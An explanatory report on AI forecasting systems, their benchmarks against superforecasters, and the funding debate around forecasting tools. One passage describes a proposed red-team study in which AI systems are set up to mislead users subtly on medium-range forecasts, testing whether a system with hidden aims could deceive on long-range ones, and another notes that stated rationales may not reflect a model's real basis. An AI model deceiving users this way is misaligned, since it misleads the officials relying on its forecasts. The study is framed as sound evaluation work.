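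AI systems would supply the training data for short-range forecasting by writing and marking questions in bulk. Training on this much data could give a system good hunches that nobody could put into words.

Fewer forecasting questions resolve at ranges of one to twelve months, since a year contains 365 rounds of one-day questions but only one round of one-year questions. Finnveden thinks there would still be enough data to compare ways of reasoning. Developers could tell one system to start from base rates and another to start from detailed stories of how the event might happen, check that each did so, and see which forecast better. They could then train later models on the passages of reasoning that led to good forecasts. These systems could also use short-range forecasts, whose reliability would be known, as evidence.

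For forecasts more than a year out, the only thing to train on is people's opinions of the reasoning. Finnveden proposes using medium-range forecasts as a "lab" to find out which opinions deserve weight. He wants people to be able to understand the lessons. Someone could sensibly apply a lesson like "Arguments from analogy usually mislead" to a ten-year question. A 100,000-word prompt that gives good results for no known reason is much less useful, because nobody can judge whether it would still work on such a question.

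He would also have a team set up AI systems to mislead their users as subtly as possible on medium-range questions. If the users ended up with terrible forecasts and didn't notice, developers should assume that a system with hidden aims could deceive them on long-range questions too.

The scheme is most likely to fail on long-range forecasts. Staying close to the base rate may work well over three months, when little changes, but badly over ten years of rapid technological change. Three-month experiments could not reveal this.

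### Testing on the past

Past-casting avoids the wait by asking a model about past events that came after its training data ended, so researchers can score a year-ahead forecast in minutes. Finnveden would like someone to train a capable model on no data from the last three years, or perhaps the last 30 or even 300. A model whose data stopped in 1985 could forecast whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1995.

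Start-ups already use a short-range version of this, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). They give a bot a snapshot of past data, change its instructions, and see how its forecasts would have changed. They can repeat this as often as they like, which human forecasters can't do because they remember what happened. But a developer who tunes a bot many times on the same questions may improve its forecasts on those questions without making it better at others.

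The main difficulty is establishing when information became available. A forecaster needs to read news from before the event, but web pages change, and an article dated 3 March may contain a correction from June that reveals the outcome. Finnveden reports that Halawi and colleagues, who built a forecasting system in 2024, let it read only a small number of websites with trustworthy dates, which cut it off from most of the web. Other methods include looking for a page in old copies of the web, reading the dates stored in its code, and asking an AI system to guess the date. Labelling a new article as old can ruin the test by giving the forecaster information from after the event, whereas labelling an old article as new only deprives it of some evidence.

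A few leaked answers can make a system look much better than it is. Suppose a system's true average Brier score is 0.100 and the best human forecasters average 0.085. If the answers to 15% of the questions leak and the system scores zero on those, its average falls to 0.85 × 0.100 = 0.085, and it appears to match the best humans.

Developers could avoid some of these problems by training a model on text in date order and saving a copy at each stage, so that each copy has seen only text up to its own date. Finnveden would start small trials early, because developers can't switch to date order after an expensive training run has begun, and it might weaken the model. Developers who want to train on the data several times would also have to choose between finishing all the passes over older text before moving on and spreading the passes out. For tests that reach back a century or more, so little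 old text exists that developers would need AI to write most of it, and that AI would have been trained on text about what happened later.

Researchers also can't use past-casting to test whether AI advice makes people better forecasters, because the participants already know the answers. These tests need questions that haven't been resolved yet, so Finnveden thinks researchers may have to start them soon.

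### Forecasts on demand and the tools around them

An accurate forecaster is useful to officials only if they can ask it their own questions. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, an official could ask about every option she is considering.

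Scott Alexander tried the service in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). To find out whether a new philanthropic project against respiratory infections would succeed, he asked whether the rate in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes the system put the chance at 7%. Its stated reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that the project's own timetable left little room for delay, and that few people would regularly use a nasal spray to avoid a mild illness. Nobody can score this forecast until 2040, so for now readers can judge only the reasons and the company's record on shorter-term questions.

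Automated open-source intelligence would give forecasters facts that are public but scattered. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, gives two examples from a forecasting tournament. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from files published by Ethiopia's election board, and it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. A similar system could monitor criminals' discussions of a newly released AI model. It would miss anything that wasn't public, such as the developer's incident reports. These systems also still can't read some ordinary web pages.

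Scenario planning means describing possible futures in concrete detail so that people can prepare for them. In Coefficient Giving's version, a user would list some features of a possible future, and the tool would suggest events and decision points to fill it in. She might ask for a scenario in which a model's safeguards fail during an election week, and learn from it that nobody has the authority to suspend the service. The tool might also let people act out the scenario as a wargame, though Coefficient Giving doubted that current AI could keep a wargame coherent. Scenarios don't come with probabilities, and vivid detail tends to make a story seem more likely than it is, so users would also need forecasts.

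Question decomposition breaks a vague question into parts that someone can measure. The official could split the danger from the release into three parts: the chance that a capable group tries to use the system for a serious attack (say 60%), the chance that the system gives such a group decisive help (40%), and the chance that the target's defences then fail (50%). Multiplying these gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 12%. She can ask separate experts about each part, and evidence about some parts will arrive before any disaster. But small errors compound. If each estimate were 10 points higher, the answer would be 21%.

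Written rationales explain why a forecaster chose its number. Coefficient Giving thought they were important because a record of accuracy is often not enough to convince decision-makers. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published forecasts by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch with the reasoning each company's system supplied, beside forecasts by experts and Metaculus users. Readers can later compare a rationale with what happened. A rationale may still not be the real basis for the number, so Coefficient Giving also wanted tests of whether models explain their own answers accurately.

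### How AI forecasters compare with people

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared language models with people on questions from Metaculus. The models' Brier scores seemed to beat the crowd's, but a group of expert forecasters was still significantly better.

The main benchmark for comparing AI forecasters with superforecasters is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark's questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The rest are "market" questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price reflects the odds they see.

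Superforecasters were at first ahead of the best language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put their lead at 0.017 Brier points, about as much as the models improve in a year. The institute projected that the models would catch up in November 2026, with a plausible range from January 2026 to November 2027.

By July 2026, some AI systems had caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's, the top AI system, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning before it produces a final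 forecast. On market questions, it was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

The institute noted that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable every month. It planned a new round for the autumn of 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) argues that this is far too weak a basis for claiming parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest, but several of its points are good. The superforecasters in 2024 hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although experiments show that teams do better than individuals. Some "market" questions are also easy to answer from records, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Earlier in the year, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't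 Measure (Yet)* complained that the questions with known answers leaned towards the shortest time ranges.

Its most serious charge is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous critic, examined the 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of 11 August. Among those with enough finished market questions to judge, 442 had done worse than the price they saw, and none had beaten it by more than luck could explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This weakens the July result on market questions, but it doesn't favour the humans, who didn't reliably beat the price either. An official gains little from a tool that repeats a price she could look up for free. AI forecasters would be much more valuable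 on questions that have no market, and ForecastBench's only evidence on those comes from its dataset questions.

Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids some of these problems, because the humans make new forecasts every season. A team of the ten best bots competes against ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their records. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the spring season. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots forecast in the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the Pros' answers. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

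100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

where each probability is the one that the team gave to what actually happened. A score below zero means that the Pros did better. The last column of the table translates each season's average into a single example.

| Season | Bot team's average score | If the Pros gave 70% to what happened, the bots gave about | Were the Pros clearly ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
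| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% | No |

Ben Wilson of Metaculus posted the latest figures on 1 December 2026 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The summer gap between the Pros and the bots is far too small to show that the Pros were better, and the change since spring could also be due to chance. Individual Pros kept an advantage, with four of them beating every bot, but Pros filled only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so choosing good bots also matters a great deal.

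In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the site's ordinary users by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. The projection covered single models with a standard prompt, and the best purpose-built bots have improved faster.

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which hundreds of people and bots forecast the same events. Preseen's system came third in the spring of 2026. Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September an AI won for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The contestants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions covered only four months. Telling the Future compares these tournament results to exhibition matches.

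Specialised AI systems roughly matched superforecasters on short-range questions in 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. Coefficient Giving's call had suggested that general-purpose models might reach superforecaster level "before 2030", even without special training for forecasting, which now looks like a cautious estimate.

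### Forecasts that bear on a decision

Accurate forecasts often don't help anyone make a decision. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a candidate whose chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%. The election is very important, but most people wouldn't act differently because of the new figure. The funder therefore asked for forecasts that were relevant as well as accurate. A relevant forecast concerns something with large consequences and helps someone choose what to do. Coefficient Giving thought conditional forecasts, such as the level of emissions if a government introduces a certain carbon tax, would often meet both criteria.

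A useful answer for the official would be that the chance of a serious attack is 12% if she approves the release as it stands and 3% if she insists on a safeguard. She could then weigh the reduction in risk against the safeguard's drawbacks.

But it is unclear whether AI forecasters are good at conditional questions. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that the institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The researchers expected gradual improvement, and thought AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters. They were preparing a better test.

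Even correct conditional forecasts can mislead. Suppose that officials require safeguards only for the riskiest systems, and that 6% of those systems then cause an incident, compared with 2% of the less risky systems without safeguards. A forecaster could correctly report that incidents are three times as likely where there is a safeguard. But if 12% of the riskiest systems would have caused an incident without one, the safeguard has halved their risk of an incident. Officials need to know the safeguard's effect, which nobody can observe directly. The institute's researchers are studying this problem in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on to measure its effect.

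AI forecasters also predict AI progress poorly, which is a serious problem for a programme about the risks of AI. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a small set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. Some experts think this is a single large mistake that affects many connected questions and may not recur. Others suspect that starting from base rates, which works well elsewhere, fails in this field. Telling a system to assume rapid progress doesn't help, because it raises all its estimates without working out the consequences.

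Superforecaster level may also be too low a standard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* followed up a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject specialists made forecasts about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. An AI that matches superforecasters might therefore do no better than the official's own specialists, though it would be far cheaper and faster.

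The clearest cases of people acting on AI forecasts come from trading, where a forecast leads directly to a decision. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and costs 50 cents, a trader who trusts a forecast of 60% buys it and expects to gain 10 cents. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch had grown a $100,000 stake on the prediction market Kalshi by 6% since June, and that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Reports like these favour successful traders, because those who lose money have little reason to announce it.

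There is much less evidence from governments. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane says some customers use the company's forecasts when deciding on trades. Mantic also supplies a large American firm with scenarios of how regulation in its industry might develop, and has worked for the British government. The article doesn't name any policy that a forecast changed. *Telling the Future* suggests that using forecasts well may now be harder than making them.

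## What did the funders pay for, and what came of it?

In its call, Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $8–10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. It expected typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. At those sizes, the budget would fund 8 to 100 projects, or 16 to 20 if the average grant were $500,000.

The funder's forecasting team judged each proposal on its chance of success and how much it could improve high-stakes decisions if it succeeded. Applicants could show that success was likely with a realistic budget, evidence that a similar method had worked before, or relevant experience, such as a background in machine learning, a record as a forecaster, or an app with many users. They could show that the project would matter by explaining how it improved on existing methods, giving evidence that decision-makers wanted it,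 or linking it to global catastrophic risks.

Coefficient Giving told applicants that a successful proposal might well lack the last two. This makes sense for early research, since a team would struggle to find a minister who wants a tool that nobody has built. But it also meant the programme could fund accurate tools that no official had asked for, and use by decision-makers is one of the least certain steps in the theory of change.

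The funder held companies and individuals to a higher standard than nonprofits, although several of the best AI forecasters of 2026 came from companies. It also warned that, though it favored forecasting over other reasoning tools, that preference might reverse.

### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications on 7 February 2026. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund, whose staff were running the call. It would still review the proposals it had received, but it expected to support fewer projects than planned. It had told applicants to expect an answer within six to eight weeks, so those who applied on the last day were due to hear between 20 March and 3 April, around when the fund became inactive.

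Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the closure in that notice or on the fund's page, and named no project that won money under the call. It also didn't say there how much of the $8–10 million it spent, or how it divided the money between forecasting and other reasoning tools.

Coefficient Giving began reviewing proposals in December 2025 and announced the fund's closure less than three months later, before any project from the call could have succeeded or failed. The results of these grants therefore can't have persuaded it to close the fund. The results of earlier grants may have. Those grants paid for forecasting platforms, research on methods, tournaments, and efforts to get decision-makers to use forecasts.

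The closure changes which projects are likely to win money. A forecasting project that applies to the funder's programme on transformative AI probably has to compete with other work on AI risk, such as research on making models safe. An AI-biorisk forecast could do well there, but a general fact-checker would have a harder time.

### Was forecasting worth the money?

When Tereick announced the programme in February 2024, several readers questioned whether forecasting was a good use of charitable money, and he added a reply to them. Soon after the fund closed, Marcus Abramovitch renewed the criticism in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026). Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, for about a year, and he points out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

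Abramovitch's main complaint is that he knows of almost no case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something donors care about. He estimates that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to wherever it will do the most good, have put nearly $100 million into forecasting. Donors to other causes can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, or to some 200,000 lives saved by an anti-malaria charity. He accepts that it was reasonable to try a few grants in the hope of a very large success, but thinks this approach also commits a donor to stopping when the success doesn't come.

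He also argues that if forecasts were valuable, donors would mostly pay good forecasters to answer important questions. Instead, they have mostly paid for platforms and software. He suspects the reason is cultural, because people in this movement enjoy forecasting as a game and it lets them feel useful.

Nobody in the discussion had an agreed count of the money.

| Sum | What it covers | Who gave the figure |
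| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly $100 million | All forecasting money from effective altruist donors, including investments in companies | Abramovitch |
| $15.9 million | Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund in 2025 | A reader who replied to him |
| Perhaps $10 million a year | Donors concerned with AI and the long-term future, counting some projects that many would not call forecasting | Another reader |
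| At least $5 million a year | Coefficient Giving's forecasting grants in 2026 and 2027, after the fund's closure | Abramovitch's expectation |

Abramovitch took his totals from the funder's published grants and got at least one wrong. He listed the Swift Centre, which trains and advises organisations on forecasting, among groups that had received millions. A staff member replied that it had not and that most of its income came from clients, and Abramovitch promised a correction. The total could be off by tens of millions without weakening his argument much, because he considers the benefits close to nothing.

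Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote the longest defence. He says the institute has informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards, advised senior American national security officials and contributed to research at government agencies, but that he can't give details because of confidentiality. He can show that policy reports and newspapers cite the institute's work widely. He also gives one publicly traceable example, the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk. Its forecasters predicted that most existing tests of AI ability would soon become too easy, and that progress on them would not settle disagreements about AI's effects. Coefficient Giving told the institute that these forecasts had contributed to its decision to launch a call for better tests, and the call cites the tournament.

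This is real influence on a decision, and outsiders can check part of it. But the decision-maker funded the institute and had staff who already made forecasts as part of their work, so the case is weak evidence about whether a minister without that habit would have taken notice.

A reader of the exchange complained that Rosenberg's reply would be nearly empty without its material on AI, and that the institute should therefore have to compete with everything else that might make AI safer. Rosenberg agreed with the comparison and said most of the institute's money had gone to forecasts about AI or to automating forecasting, including ForecastBench. On confidentiality, he said the institute had shown its evidence mainly to its funders and let them judge its value. Whatever Coefficient Giving saw, it closed the dedicated fund but kept making what it calls key forecasting grants, which suggests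 it found the evidence neither worthless nor overwhelming.

Some defenders conceded much of Abramovitch's case. The Swift Centre's staff member thinks forecasting has probably received too much money, and that most of it went wrongly to platforms and research. What donors never funded, in this view, is the work of helping particular institutions use forecasts. The centre says it was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. A grant investigator at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, separated four things that donors had lumped together:

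- better forecasting methods
- new platforms to make forecasting popular
- forecasting teams inside influential institutions
- good forecasts for anyone to use

The investigator thinks further spending on precision is probably a waste, because no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. Saying 65% when the true probability is 63% worsens a forecaster's Brier score by only 0.0004 (0.02²) on average. The investigator would rather fund a forecasting team inside an institution. Founders Pledge had recently paid to set one up at a think tank on international security, and nearly everyone the investigator consulted described the forecasts as almost a by-product. They expected the benefit to come from having to write down clear questions, find out where colleagues disagreed, and make people's judgements comparable.

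### Why not just ask three clever people?

Abramovitch thinks that a decision-maker could learn more by asking three clever people than by running a forecasting market. Eva Vivalt, an economist who works on a platform where researchers predict the results of social science experiments, replied that in her data, averaging several people's forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%. Small statistical adjustments to the average cut the remaining error by about 60% again, leaving about 16% of the original error.

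A simplified calculation shows how far this answers him. Suppose that 40% of one person's error is a mistake everybody shares, and that the other 60% is individual and cancels out as more people join. With n independent forecasters, the remaining error is then

0.4 + 0.6 ÷ n

which gives 0.60 for three people, 0.52 for five and 0.46 for ten. Three people already capture two-thirds of what a huge crowd could achieve, so Abramovitch is largely right about the value of attracting thousands of forecasters to a platform. But no number of clever people gets below 0.4 by averaging alone. The drop to 0.16 comes from adjustments that somebody had to discover through research on forecasting. Vivalt's evidence concerns experiments in social science, where many of the forecasters are experts, and the adjustments might work less well on a question about cyberattacks.

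She also proposed a way to estimate the benefit. The organisations she knows of that take some interest in forecasts spend over $100 billion a year between them. An analyst could estimate what share of that spending forecasts inform, and how much they improve it. If forecasts informed 1% of the spending, or $1 billion, and made that part 1.6% more effective, the benefit would cover the $15.9 million that the fund granted in 2025. If they made it 0.16% more effective, the benefit would be a tenth of that. Abramovitch distrusts such estimates because people are bad at judging small percentages. Vivalt replied that the share need not be a guess, since an organisation can record which of its programmes use forecasts. The improvement would still be very hard to measure, and the organisations might have taken up forecasting without the donors.

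Others argued that the most influential forecasting had little to do with probabilities. Eli Lifland co-wrote AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. In another discussion of Abramovitch's post, he agreed that ordinary forecasting had a poor record. He prefers long investigations that offer new ways of thinking. A forecaster in the original discussion, who believes that the American vice-president read AI 2027, asked why the scenario shouldn't count as a success.

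Abramovitch answered that the scenario would prove badly wrong even if events took twice as long as it describes, and that people who warn about AI would then look foolish. Lifland shares some of this worry. He sees about a one-in-three chance that robots will occupy a fifth of the oceans by the end of 2032, while the scenario has them filling large parts of the oceans by early 2030. Influence alone therefore doesn't show that a project did good. When the Swift Centre cited its work for leading AI companies as evidence of impact, one person replied that working with those companies, except perhaps Anthropic, probably speeds up AI dangerously, but held this view only weakly and thought the opposite view was almost as strong.

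Abramovitch's standard suits charities with countable results, but it is harsh on forecasting, where a few decisions may account for nearly all the value. Rosenberg would rather compare the institute with think tanks and producers of public data, though he admits that most attempts to evaluate those have disappointed him. But outsiders can't tell a programme whose benefits are rare and confidential from one with no benefits, so donors who accept the looser standard need some other way to find out if they are wrong. The dispute is mostly about human forecasters and their platforms. AI forecasters remove the cost and delay, which were real obstacles, but someone still has to get forecasts into institutions that make decisions, a job that most people in the argument agreed donors had neglected.

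### The Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning

The Future of Life Foundation's 2025 fellowship started with people rather than finished proposals. The foundation described it as "between a research fellowship and a startup incubator". Over twelve weeks, fellows were to explore possible applications, then draw up plans and build prototypes, with advice from specialists and a shared office. At the end, the foundation invited them to present their work to possible funders, including itself. The stipend was $25,000 to $50,000, a quarter to half of the smallest grant that Coefficient Giving considered typical.

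One prototype is Deep Future, a scenario-planning tool by Gordon Brander. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who met Brander at the fellowship, describes it in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (2026). Brander wrote the first version with AI coding assistants. The user answers a series of questions about a scenario, and the tool returns an analysis of the forces at work in it and how they are connected. For example, an official could use it to explore what might happen if a model's safeguards failed in an election week. Deep Future closely resembles the scenario planner in Coefficient Giving's call. In April 2026, six months after the fellowship ended, people could try the app or join its waiting list.

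Sempere's newsletter describes the work of two more builders from the same circle. His own project, Sentinel, watches for early signs of large-scale catastrophes, and he offered readers some of the software it uses to sift posts on Reddit and X. He also recommends Nathan Young, who builds AI systems that write Community Notes and made a dashboard of Iran-related risks. The notes are the easiest of these products to assess, because X publishes their ratings. Sempere asked readers to introduce Young to people working on notes at Meta and TikTok, which suggests that his work had not yet spread beyond X.

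These recommendations come from a friend and include no user numbers or examples of decisions. Sempere says he hoped his list would help the projects succeed by generating excitement about them.

When a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked how to make tools like these happen, the reply was that the foundation and other incubators were putting some effort into it. Deep Future outlasted the fellowship, a respectable result for a twelve-week experiment, but it is only one project, and it is unclear how many of the others lasted as long.

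The foundation then ran a competition on building trustworthy knowledge bases with AI, offering about $200,000 in prizes, the equivalent of four to eight stipends. Unlike a stipend, a prize pays only for a result, so the foundation can attract many more attempts for the same money. But prizes shift the risk to entrants, and people who can't afford three months without pay are less likely to take part. The foundation also had a researcher work on Forethought's design sketches, which cost little and describe products for others to build.

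### Other sources of money

Several other organisations fund similar work for different reasons. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports ambitious technology, has a standing call on automating research and forecasting, with four deadlines a year. Its grants usually range from $10,000 to over $300,000, and it gives out $4.5–5.5 million a year. The forecasting half of the call closely resembles Finnveden's list. It covers systems that write large numbers of questions with automatically checkable answers, tools for past-casting, and forecasts with a clear trail of sources that institutions can audit. Foresight's past grants include an open-source forecasting assistant and a test of whether AI systems forecast better after debating each other. One grantee, Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus, reported the results of the contests between bots and professional forecasters.

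The other half of the call pays for AI systems that generate hypotheses and carry out experiments. Foresight wants them to work on safety, among other subjects, but Finnveden would count much of this work as building rather than understanding. A single programme can thus support both kinds of work whose balance he wants to shift.

The Cosmos Institute and FIRE, an American free speech organisation, chose 27 builders for the first round of their AI and truth-seeking grants, announced in Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* (2025). FIRE worries that people might grow used to an authority, electronic or academic, telling them what is true. A supporter with that worry might dislike a fact-checker that issues verdicts but welcome one that only traces a claim to its source. The Mozilla Foundation's interest in the subject came from its concern with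 democracy. When it invited applications for its *Democracy x AI Cohort*, tools for fact-checking and for building consensus were among the most competitive areas.

Long-term funders may be scarce. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) made some of the best-known software in the field, including Squiggle, a programming language for estimates with uncertain numbers. Coefficient Giving cited an AI tool built on Squiggle as an example of what it wanted, and QURI's founder, Ozzie Gooen, advised on the call. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026), he announced that after about seven years, QURI would stop developing software and doing research. Squiggle and two other programs will keep running, with enough committed money for at least four years of basic upkeep, and two older ones will shut down.

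Gooen was leaving for a job on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He had felt constrained by how much computing power he could afford and had grown more worried that powerful AI would arrive soon. He told a reader who wanted to take over the work that raising money had never been easy, even for much less than $1 million a year, because most donors in this circle now prefer technical AI safety or biological risks. Two large funders had taken an interest, the FTX Future Fund and later Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, but "both closed fairly quickly". He did not blame the closure of any fund for his decision to leave.

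QURI also drew on the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing too. EA Funds is replacing it with a fund for work on transformative AI, starting with about $1 million, and hopes to raise much more. The new fund's scope overlaps substantially with the old one's, and epistemic tools could still qualify if their makers tie them to AI risk. Coefficient Giving moved its forecasting grants in a similar direction. Both funders now give less priority to general tools for better reasoning, but may give as much as before to tools aimed at decisions about AI.

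### Finding out whether the grants mattered

Seven years of QURI's work produced programs that researchers still use. The Forecasting Research Institute's money paid for a benchmark, and the fellowship helped start at least one tool. These results are easy to confirm, but they don't show whether the later steps in the theory of change happened. Looking only at surviving projects can also make the funding look more successful than it was, because abandoned prototypes leave little trace. To learn what share of the fellowship's projects lasted, an evaluator would have to follow up with every fellow, including those who took jobs elsewhere.

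Even the full list would not show what would have been built without the grants. Suppose 20 projects win grants and 14 of them have a working tool two years later. If nine of 20 similar applicants who won nothing have also built theirs, the grants account for only about five of the 14 tools. Coefficient Giving is unusually well placed to make this comparison because it cut the budget after the applications had arrived, so some teams that would have won money under the original plan probably missed out. Those teams resemble the winners more closely than ordinary rejected applicants do, though the funder presumably kept its favourites. It would only need to ask both groups what they built.

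Finding out whether a tool changes decisions requires a different kind of test. Vivalt is working on a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decision-making in her field. Such a trial could give forecasts to randomly chosen officials and not to others who face similar choices. It would work for routine decisions that many people make, such as which projects to support, but not for approving a new kind of AI system, which happens too rarely to provide a comparison group.

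Coefficient Giving could also publish its own forecasts, since its grantmakers often put probabilities on the outcomes of their grants and later check them. The last projects from the call should finish around 2028, and anyone could then compare the results with what the funder expected.

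## Would these tools be built and used without philanthropy?

Comparing the teams that won grants with those that narrowly missed would show whether the money produced tools, but not whether a donor had to pay for them, because an AI company might have released something better in the meantime.

There is a strong case for leaving this work to the market. AI companies already earn money from models that are accurate and reason well, and they spend far more on this than the $8–10 million that Coefficient Giving had planned. Each new model can also do much of what outside developers had added to the last one. A nonprofit might spend a year teaching a model to search the news before it makes a forecast, and then the next version might do so without prompting. An estimate in Astral Codex Ten puts general-purpose models about six months behind specialised forecasters, which gives a rough idea of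 how long such a lead lasts. Coefficient Giving's typical project was to run for at least that long, between six months and two years.

The profit motive doesn't always favour accuracy, though. One reader of Forethought's 2026 article on automated development hopes that wider business use will reward systems for being correct over being pleasant, while Coefficient Giving thought that market pressure made flattery worse. Both could be right about different customers. A firm that uses a model to write software discovers the model's mistakes and loses money from them, whereas a voter who believes a false burglary figure may never find out, and the mistake does her almost no harm. Companies will therefore probably supply more accuracy where customers notice errors and lose money from them than they will elsewhere.

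### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that AI methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that encode what people know about a subject. The lesson is bitter for researchers who spent years on the losing approach. Forethought's appendices mention automated translation, where deep learning (training large neural networks on data) made earlier generations of software obsolete.

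The same could happen to a forecasting tool. A developer might make a model follow the steps good forecasters use: find the base rate, list reasons on each side, then adjust. These steps could help a weak model a great deal, but a stronger model trained on a huge number of questions may have found better methods, and following the steps would then make its forecasts worse.

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden tries to avoid wasted work by ruling out projects that more computing power will make unnecessary. He prefers projects that turn computing power into something useful, such as software that can produce unlimited training questions. He also rules out work that industry has huge incentives to do and will do better, such as training models on synthetic data (text written by AI) and building agents that can work for longer or use websites designed for people. His own plans include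 a model that knows nothing of the past century, which would need mostly synthetic training data, but he still advises against researching how to train on such data because the companies will do it anyway.

Experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth pass both filters, because they need human participants and time for events to happen, which extra computing power can't provide. Writing and marking forecasting questions in bulk also passes, though Finnveden worried in 2024 that models weren't yet good enough to make it easy. About a year later, researchers had trained a model on some 50,000 AI-written questions, so even a project that passes both filters may not stay neglected for long.

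Finnveden thinks short-lived improvements still have some value, because the people who make them learn skills they can use on later models, and the improvements can serve as demonstrations. He also suggests doing some of the work inside AI companies, where developers can use unreleased models and learn what the staff need. This concedes part of the objection, since a team paid by an AI company has little need for philanthropic funding.

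Ozzie Gooen, the founder of QURI, gave similar warnings in notes that Finnveden listed among earlier work. Gooen was enthusiastic about the field but thought its projects were most likely to fail by having no effect. He expected companies to take the most obvious opportunities, which could leave nonprofits struggling to find a role.

Much of Gooen's concern was about scaffolding, the software that developers build around a model to make it useful for a particular job. Suppose a model can edit a long document only by slowly rewriting all of it. A developer could write scaffolding that gets a list of changes from the model and applies them, or the AI company could speed up editing in the model itself, which would make the scaffolding pointless. He thought that if most improvements came from changes to the models, only the large companies might be able to do useful work. He also pointed out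 that users tend to settle on one or two systems, so they could ignore a small competitor even if it had a few excellent features.

Gooen thought scaffolding was expensive too, and didn't expect anyone to build a great forecasting system to win a prize of less than $50,000. That now looks too pessimistic, given how little Jeffrey Liang spent on the system that won him the Metaculus Cup. But cheap scaffolding doesn't strengthen the case for grants much, because somebody will probably build a tool without a grant if one person can do it in a month of full-time work.

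### What a few months can change

Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob accept much of this. In Forethought's 2025 article, they say it is hard to imagine a donor bringing an important application forward by decades. But they think markets have gaps and need time to work. Money and talent are still pouring into AI, which suggests that many good opportunities remain, since investors would have little reason to put in more if companies had already taken them all. So a donor who moves people and money towards a neglected tool should be able to speed it up somewhat.

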